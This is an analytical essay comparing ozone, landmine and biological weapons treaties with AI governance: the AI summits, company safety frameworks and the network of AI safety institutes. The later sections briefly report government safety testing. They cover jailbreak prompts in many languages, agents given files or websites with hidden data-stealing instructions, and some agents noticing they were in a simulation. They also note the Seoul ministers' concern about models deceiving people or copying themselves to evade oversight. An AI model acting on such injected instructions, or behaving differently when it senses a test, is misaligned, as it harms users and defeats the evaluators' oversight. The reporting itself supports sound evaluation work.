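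Low cost explains the 1987 targets better than the later cuts. Those targets reflected what the industry thought it could manage with enough research. That research made further cuts cheaper, and in 1990 and 1992 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete ban. Within a decade of the protocol, CFC production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%. In the journal version published in 2025, Dugoua uses this history to qualify the theory that states reach agreements only when cooperation is cheap. A modest agreement can lower the cost of the next one. But companies had to believe in the first agreement before they would invest, and the trade limits helped persuade them that their competitors would face the same rules.

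### Banning landmines without the great powers

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on or near them, often years after a war has ended. In the mid-1990s the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted governments to prohibit them completely. Governments first took up the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. After about two years of work, they adopted an amended protocol in May 1996 that required mines to be detectable, and those scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves, but did not ban them. In November 2026, American and Russian opposition similarly kept the same forum from agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

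Canada then started separate talks. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa in October 1996 and ended the meeting by inviting governments back in fourteen months to sign a finished ban. The United States preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, which worked by consensus and included Russia and China, but talks there never began. American delegates came to the final talks in Oslo in September 1997 and asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, a nine-year delay for key duties and permission to keep mines packaged with anti-tank weapons. The other delegations refused these terms, and the United States could not block the text because the Oslo rules let a two-thirds majority decide.

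Delegates adopted the landmine treaty on 18 September 1997, eleven months after the first Ottawa meeting, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, fifteen months after signature. Canada's Library of Parliament calls this the fastest entry into force of any multilateral arms treaty. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect faster, but it needed only three ratifications, compared with forty for the landmine treaty.

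The treaty allows no reservations and forbids its members to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. States that wanted an exemption had to stay out, and the United States, Russia and China did. All three eventually accepted the weaker text of 1996. The two negotiations therefore produced a weaker agreement that includes these three powers and a stricter one that does not. The stricter one entered into force only three months after the other. Governments kept the weaker rules for states outside the ban.

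Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's yearly survey, reports that 94 members have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine its 2010 deadline, and both still hold some mines. Clearing mined land has been slower. Members aimed to finish by 2025, but only five have done so since 2014.

### What outsiders did, and why some members left

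Supporters of the ban expected it to shame even the states that refused to sign. The American record is the best evidence for this. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) notes that the United States used mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new ones and paid more than any other country for clearing them. But it had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the ban cannot have started this restraint, though it may have helped sustain it. American governments later loosened their own limits. The Biden administration sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on their use.

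Russia used mines in Chechnya soon after the treaty took effect, and has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Myanmar, which is also outside the treaty, has increased its use in recent years. The Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Myanmar recorded 1,891 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most of any country for the third year in a row. Landmine Monitor still lists twelve outside states as producers because they have not promised to stop, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. China is among the other eight. Outsiders with little need for mines mostly held back, unlike those fighting major ground wars, but nobody knows how many would have done so without the treaty.

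Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited the invasion of Ukraine by Russia, which is not a member. Finland and Poland had become full members only in 2012, after years of hesitation, and both now plan to produce mines, as does Lithuania. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the other members say the text does not permit. A member may leave on six months' notice, but not while it is in an armed conflict. The treaty still has 162 parties, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). The withdrawals have barely changed that number, but they have removed most of the members that border Russia, which are among those where the ban mattered most.

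### The protocol that one government refused

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three original sponsors, ran a large secret weapons program after joining, which President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992. In 1991 the members asked government experts whether it was technically possible to check compliance, and the experts assessed 21 methods. A special conference in 1994 set up a group, open to all members, to draft a binding protocol. The group began work in January 1995 and made its decisions by consensus.

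By March 2001 the negotiating group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had written a complete compromise text. Members would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to sites chosen at random and submit to an investigation if another member accused them of cheating. On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the text and that changes to it could not solve the problem. The United States argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheater, because a weapons plant can look much like a vaccine plant, but would expose work on defenses against biological attack and the trade secrets of American companies.

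Iran and several other developing countries were also difficult, because they wanted the protocol to weaken Western export controls on biological equipment. But most delegations were ready to keep working from Tóth's text, and nobody could find a way around the need for American consent. If the talks failed, the existing convention would stay in force without inspections, so the United States, which was content with it, had no reason to bargain.

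The other members could have tried to adopt the protocol among themselves, as the landmine states had done with their treaty. They probably held back because the United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and defensive research program, so an inspection system without it would have missed much of the relevant activity. In December 2001 the American delegation proposed ending the drafting group's mandate, and a year later the members settled for annual meetings. They did not set up another working group with verification in its remit until December 2022.

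In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) accepts that the collapse of the biological weapons talks showed how hard it is to design inspections that are both effective and acceptable, and concludes that work on verifying AI should start early. The chronology supports this only in part. The biological weapons negotiators studied verification for two years before anyone drafted a treaty, but they still lacked a method that the American government believed would catch cheats without imposing unacceptable burdens. Starting early on AI verification will help only if the work produces such a method, which may require trial inspections at real companies as well as talks.

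### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI has few producers, which makes it more like CFCs than landmines or biological weapons. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a handful of governments could regulate most of the industry. By contrast, more than fifty states had made landmines at some time, and thousands of ordinary laboratories have equipment that could grow a pathogen. A treaty on frontier models could therefore copy the ozone protocol's ratification threshold, but count computing power instead of consumption. On Epoch AI's figures, a two-thirds threshold would require the United States to ratify but not China. To require both, the treaty would have to name them or set the threshold above 90%.

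Concentration also limits how well the trade penalties would work for AI. They worked in the 1980s because the two largest users, the United States and the European Community, were members from the start, and non-members depended on trade with them. An AI agreement without the United States could not put the same pressure on non-members.

The landmine ban is a better guide where each country's efforts add up, as they do in safety research or in rules against AI-enabled fraud. Each stockpile that a member destroyed helped, whatever Russia did, so it made sense to go ahead without the great powers. The biological weapons talks are a closer parallel for weakest-link risks.

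Compliance was easiest to check for ozone. CFCs came from a limited number of factories, and the gases can be measured in the air. After 2012, monitoring stations detected new emissions of one banned CFC, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The landmine treaty has no inspectorate, but mines leave craters, fragments and victims, which campaigners can document. Biological research leaves almost no evidence that outsiders can see.

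Limits on AI computing power could be checked from the outside to some degree, because large data centers use a great deal of electricity and rely on chips that few companies make. But only people with access to a company's staff and records can see whether it tested a model honestly or ignored a worrying result. An agreement about the quality of testing would therefore need inspectors inside the companies, and governments would raise the same objection about trade secrets and defense work that the United States raised in 2001.

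The burden of compliance is the least encouraging comparison. CFC makers could sell the replacement, and a rule that bound all of them put none at much of a disadvantage to the others. An AI company that holds back a model has nothing to sell in its place, and it loses ground to any competitor the agreement does not cover. For landmines, the burden changed after states had joined. Finland joined the treaty in 2012 but decided in 2025 that it needed mines, because a neighbor outside the treaty had gone to war. A government might likewise accept limits on AI while its rivals seem far behind and drop them when the gap closes. Drafters could require longer notice before withdrawal, but Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty suggests that a state will not wait out the notice period if it believes its survival is at stake.

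## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have agreed on AI declarations much faster than they agreed on the ozone and landmine treaties, because a declaration needs no ratification. They held four summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and each produced a text on schedule. A reluctant government can weaken the text or refuse to sign it, but it can hardly delay it, because a summit has a fixed date and a host who wants something to announce. The summits therefore mainly show how broad coverage affects the depth of commitments.

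### Bletchley names the danger

Britain announced the first summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace the idea to a House of Lords committee's 2018 proposal for a London summit on AI ethics. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the matter urgent. They note that Britain lacks the American government's influence over the AI industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight, so convening the others was one of the few ways it could lead.

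Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". The signatories promised only to study the risks together and write their own national policies, "recognising our approaches may differ", and they set no deadline except to meet again in 2024. The declaration required little of a government that already had an AI policy. Its main achievement was that the United States and China accepted the same description of the danger.

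A smaller group went further on the second day by supporting cooperation between governments and developers on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and the leaders of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China was not in this group.

### Three texts in Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and divided its work among three groups. The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. They backed new public safety institutes and, in an annex, said they aimed to link them in an international network. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration and the other government texts.

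Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day, the most specific safety text governments have produced at any of the summits. They recognized that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to work with companies to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the following summit in France.

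Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but did not sign this one, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, officials wrote that China had joined the day's discussions in person and that they looked forward to more engagement, but they did not explain why China had not signed. They also described the signatories as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", which is stronger than the ambition the ministers had stated. The Paris summit nine months later produced no such thresholds.

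### The companies' promise

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. One was the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, although China's government signed nothing at the summit. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set out the level at which a risk became "intolerable" and how the company would stay below it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below that level, the company would not develop or deploy the model. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but added that regulation would have to accompany them.

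Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) names them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. The twenty signatories cover the industry better than most government texts do, since they include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign. However, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes a Chinese equivalent from December 2024, in which both companies and fifteen others pledged to test models before release.

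Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. The twelve included ten of the original sixteen signatories but only two of the four that joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. All three Chinese signatories had therefore missed the deadline, including the company whose open-weight model led the field in October 2026.

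The promise changed some companies' behavior. It required little of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had frameworks before Seoul, but nine other companies followed with their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, which suggests that the Paris deadline had some effect.

The frameworks often fall short of what the companies had agreed to write. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six contain both, so fewer than a third of the signatories have put the central promise into their own rules. Those six belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

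*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because those industries had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause. The study graded documents, so a company might behave better or worse than its score suggests.

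Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If one developer lowers its safeguards, others can then lower theirs without breaking their own rules, and the least careful company sets the standard, much as Underdal's least enthusiastic state does. In February 2026 Anthropic, the highest scorer, issued version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer required it to pause on its own while competitors went ahead. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged the company to reverse a change in that version in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute also judged that the industry's frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers.

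Lawmakers have since made part of the promise compulsory. Since 1 January 2026, nineteen months after the Seoul summit, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law. The companies' frameworks gave legislators a model, but the first ones predate the summit, and California might have acted even if the summit had not happened.

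### Paris without Washington and London

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed its statement on the day, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), and the count later reached 61. The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also called for wider access to the technology and opposed market concentration. They acknowledged the work at Bletchley and Seoul but added no new safety duties.

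The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate reason, and that a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would support only initiatives in the "national interest". The two governments seem to have objected for opposing reasons. Vice President J. D. Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. British officials complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

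The text was also largely settled before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the EU's member governments had endorsed it by the evening of 6 February, a day after the vote opened and four days before the summit. To reopen it for the Americans, France would have had to ask 27 governments to approve a new version. France went ahead without the United States, the leading AI power, and the statement was not delayed.

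### New Delhi brings everyone back

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series to be held in the Global South. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries as endorsers, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the United States, Britain, China and Russia. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government portal Vikaspedia, gives a later total of 91 endorsers.

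The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration, and "voluntary" appears ten times. The passage closest to the subject of safety recognizes the importance of "security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. The endorsers also took note of a voluntary platform for sharing testing tools and benchmarks, which could be useful, but no government committed to testing a model, reporting an incident or defining a threshold.

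| Text | Governments | Signed by the US, UK and China? | Main safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | All three | Shared warning of catastrophic harm; joint study of risks |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 and the EU | US and UK | Support for safety institutes and a network of them |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | US and UK | Plan to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
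| Paris, February 2025 | 58 signatories, later 61 | China only | Safety among several general aims |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 and the EU | All three | Recognition of security and voluntary measures by industry |

### Did more signatures mean less safety?

The table is consistent with the claim that agreements contain less about safety as more countries join, but it covers only four meetings, and several other things changed over the same period. The Seoul texts are evidence against the claim, because the 27 ministers wrote more about severe risks than the ten leaders did.

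The signatories also fit the claim poorly. According to the Indian embassy's list, 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries, all but Nigeria and Türkiye, endorsed the New Delhi text. Most of the governments that warned of catastrophe in 2023 therefore accepted a text that omitted it. Most of the newcomers have no frontier developers to restrain, so they had almost nothing to lose by repeating the warning, and it is hard to see why it would have been dropped because they joined.

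The hosts' priorities explain more, because a host that wants companies to build data centers has little reason to open with a warning about their products. Britain convened a safety summit. France used its turn to attract investment and promote open and sustainable AI. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as shifting attention toward development and practical uses. Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put a $200 billion investment boost in the headline beside the declaration.

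Elections mattered too, but mainly by changing which governments resisted. Britain changed government in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025, and the new American administration was openly hostile to safety rules. Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi had led France and India since before Bletchley, so a change of leader cannot explain the agendas they chose as hosts. Governments were also starting to treat AI as a matter of national security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the New Delhi text has "security" where earlier ones had "safety".

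American reluctance probably shaped the New Delhi wording. The Trump administration could sign a text built on voluntary, industry-led measures, and India got the American signature that France had not. The draft dated 10 February in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) already had the final safety passage, so the leaders did not weaken it at the summit. But that draft had already been revised, and the weakening could have come from India at the start or from another government's objections later. In Underdal's terms, India treated the United States as pivotal and France did not, but neither approach produced a strong safety text.

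A broad agenda may have done as much damage as a broad membership. The British civil society group Global Partners Digital complained in *The AI Governance Void* (2026) that almost every AI topic came up somewhere in New Delhi, which made it difficult to build a coalition around any of them. It suggested that middle powers concentrate on a few goals, such as red lines for certain uses and standard incident reports. Macron's nine-government Paris Call followed eight months later.

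### What the summits left behind

Their defenders can point to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and how to manage its risks. Britain announced the report at Bletchley, with Bengio as its leader, and the government told Parliament that it would help build a shared understanding of frontier AI. An interim version was ready for Seoul and the full report for Paris, less than fifteen months after Bletchley. A second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out shortly before New Delhi.

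The report avoided the problem that weakened the declarations because no government could strike out a finding. About thirty governments nominated experts to advise on it, but the writers had full discretion over the content. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. This independence allowed the writers to describe risks that the New Delhi signatories left out, but it also means that no government has to act on them.

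The scientific exchange has lasted better than the diplomatic one. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities and is meant to complement the report. More than a hundred people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The summits also produced the plan for a network of safety institutes, and Britain set up the first institute around the time of Bletchley. Both the consensus and the network concern research, where free-riding does little harm.

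Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. In La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, says his country wants everyone to take part, including developing countries, and wants closer links between rule-making, science and practical use. He also wants governance to be operational. Speaking for a coalition of about forty countries, he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as dangers. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will run the preparations with a budget of nearly six million francs. The gap between the New Delhi and Geneva summits will be sixteen months, compared with just over six between Bletchley and Seoul.

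## The network of national AI safety institutes

Governments carried out one of their summit plans fairly quickly. In Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they wanted to link their public AI safety bodies, and six months later the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting. Its members have since run three joint tests and written common guidance for evaluating AI models. They have also renamed the network, removing the word "safety".

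### From Seoul to San Francisco

The founding text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), required very little. The signatories "intend" to coordinate, the steps they take "may include" sharing information about models, and the network is a "shared ambition" with no date attached. Nobody had to found an institute to sign, but the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported that Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had all set up institutes since the Bletchley summit, and that the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit. The network mostly connected bodies that already existed, which helps explain why it formed so quickly.

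The United States hosted the network's launch in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The US institute, part of the national standards agency NIST, became the network's first chair, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that the United States instead named Kenya, which had not signed, as the last member.

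At the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The American share, $3.8 million, was to come from the foreign aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration closed the following July. The members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility, but did not agree on what level of risk would be too high.

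### What the ten members may do

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations". Nine of the ten can test models and advise governments or companies, but they cannot order a developer to do anything, and they get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The exception is the EU's AI Office, which also enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

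*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines who does the network's work by recording each member's documented role in the three joint tests. The last two columns below show the counts. A member counts as leading a test if it led any part of it.

| Member | Body | What it may do | Tests led | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced in late 2025; the industry department took part before that | Test, advise | 0 | 2 |
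| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Test, advise | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | AI Office | Test, advise, regulate | 0 | 1 |
| France | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | Test, advise | 0 | 1 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Test, advise | 1 | 1 |
| Kenya | AI Safety Institute | Test, advise | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Test, advise | 3 | 3 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Test, advise | 0 | 1 |
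| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Test, advise | 3 | 3 |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test, advise | 1 | 1 |

On paper, the network covers the industry well. Its members include the United States and account for 58 of the 89 notable models on Stanford HAI's list for 2025.

China is the most important country missing from the network, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out when Washington announced the members. China had not signed the Seoul leaders' texts, and the American hosts were unlikely to invite it, since they used the launch to announce a task force meant partly to stop adversaries from misusing American AI. Its absence matters less for testing than for policy, because Chinese companies publish the parameters of many of their best models, so other countries' institutes can examine them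 without permission. The American center did this with DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The network has not reported doing so, and the models it has named came from Meta, Mistral and Google.

India is also outside the network, although it has its own safety institute and hosted the 2026 summit, where the members planned to meet. The members have tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute taking part.

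### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used public benchmarks (standard sets of questions) on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. The mathematics and reading questions were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, explains that the institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to test together.

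Their results differed more than one would expect from three competent teams testing the same model. In mathematics, the Americans measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. After sharing code and logs, the teams found that they had used different limits on answer length and different rules for extracting the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

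The reading scores were 82.7 for the Americans, 77.5 for the Singaporeans and 73.3 for the British, and debugging could not close the gap. The American team had spent longer refining its instructions to the model and had let it reason step by step. Its score is a better estimate of what the model can do, while the lower scores better estimate what it does when a user simply asks. If governments had agreed on a rule for models scoring above 80, it would have covered this model in Washington but not in London or Singapore.

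In its next test, presented in Paris in February 2025, the network examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore and Japan led this work. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), and gave them to Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and native speakers checked the grades.

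*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaking. The automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu ones. Most often, it had approved an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

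People also disagreed about what counted as harmful. The Canadian reviewers judged Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts written to test misuse no longer described misuse. The figures come from a single run in each language, often with few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

Britain led a separate cybersecurity part, which tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, including a set that France had developed. The members applied a lesson from the pilot within three months by agreeing on prompts and software before they started. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time afterward. The United States contributed only to the analysis.

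The most ambitious test, published in July 2025, covered agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Nine members took part, all but the United States. Singapore led the testing on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file or website contained hidden instructions to steal data.

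*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the other about 23%. These rates are far below those for the chat models in February, but they don't measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or using a tool incorrectly. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed for technical reasons. Some agents noticed that the test was a simulation. Two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

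For the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-source models on hacking exercises, changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Doubling the text a model could process on a task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no additional successes. An evaluator can therefore save money by finding the point where a higher token limit stops helping, although that point may be higher for more capable models.

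Members did not have equal control over the tests. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the models and built the scoring tools, while Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any test. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent test, but Singapore ran and scored them. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya had little control over the scoring in Kiswahili. Published reports may leave out some of the participants' work, and national income does not fully explain the division, since Canada was in a similar position. Still, the network's list of ten members overstates how many can check a model themselves.

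### Losing the word "safety"

After meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British technology ministry, DSIT, described the change as a response to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not explain why the old name no longer fitted or who had proposed the new one. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

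The network's two most influential members had already dropped the word "safety" from their own institutes' names. Britain did so in February 2025 to signal a focus on national security, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* notes. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Britain kept a government body that looks for dangerous capabilities, while the Trump administration wanted to distance itself from its predecessor's approach to regulation.

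Most of the other members did not rename their institutes, which suggests that not all ten had changed their minds. Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea still have AI safety institutes, and Australia announced one only weeks before the San Diego meeting. Six of the ten members therefore use the word "safety" in their institutes' names but belong to a network that leaves it out. The majority seem to have accepted the preference of a few. The United States is the most likely source of the pressure, since it was the member most hostile to the word and its departure would have weakened the network most. The evidence is circumstantial, and Britain may have wanted the change just as much.

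The network's work changed less than its name. The pilot's organizers had already written in 2024 that they were studying methods, not trying to produce findings about safety. But the public justification moved from managing risks toward building trust so that people will adopt AI. The network's main 2026 statements use the word "safety" only in the names of institutes and in the network's former name.

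The United States did not take part in the agent test, but this is weak evidence that it objected to the work. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, had scheduled the test for April to July 2025, while the US government was reorganizing its own institute. American officials attended the network's July meeting in Vancouver, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the testers used American software for some of the hacking tasks. The other members did not wait for the United States. They needed its agreement, or at least its acquiescence, to choose a common name, but they did not need it to test an agent in Korean.

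### What the 2026 papers settled

In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points the members agreed on. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, and publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They should choose whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, check the quality of the results, and report each evaluation separately. They should also state their uncertainty, make the main findings understandable to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures. Members would have found these points hard to object to, though the last reflects what the joint tests had found.

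The members left five questions open:

- whether a test should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm
- what evaluators should do first when money and time are short
- which details they should publish and which they should withhold
- how flexible a standard report should be
- how to test a complete AI system and not just the model inside it

The question about risk models matters most for safety policy. A minister can learn little from a score on a hacking benchmark unless somebody can explain what an attacker with that ability could do. Almost two years after the ministers in Seoul planned their risk thresholds, the institutes best placed to help them still had not agreed that every evaluation needs a theory of harm.

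The members finished their first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is mainly for third-party evaluators, which test models they did not build, and it extends earlier American guidance from NIST. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes its contents, which include advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping logs. Inconsistent settings and unequal effort had caused the different scores in the pilot, and the members took twenty months to turn those findings into common advice.

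Individual institutes answered three of the open questions in their own papers. Canada's institute recommended being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but not about dangerous datasets or ways around safeguards. The French institute advised evaluators to ask first which decision their results could change, and to begin with quick tests. Singapore's institute explained how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. Because they published separately, each institute could take a position without persuading the other nine, but none of these answers is the network's policy.

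The network published three joint tests in its first nine months. It then turned to writing guidance, and Adan and colleagues found no further joint test in the fifteen months to October 2026. The members plan to write about agents next, more than a year after they jointly tested them. The network's membership has not changed since the launch.

### Two institutes can see more than ten

On 1 April 2024, seven weeks before the Seoul statement, Britain and the United States signed an agreement to develop tests together. On 19 November, the day before the network's launch, their institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the model's release, they had tested its biological, hacking and software-development abilities and tried to break its safeguards. In December they published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1.

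The pair took seven and a half months to go from agreement to first published test, while the larger network took six. But the pair's testing went deeper. It tested a leading company's unreleased model for dangerous abilities, while the network was giving school mathematics problems to a model that anyone could download.

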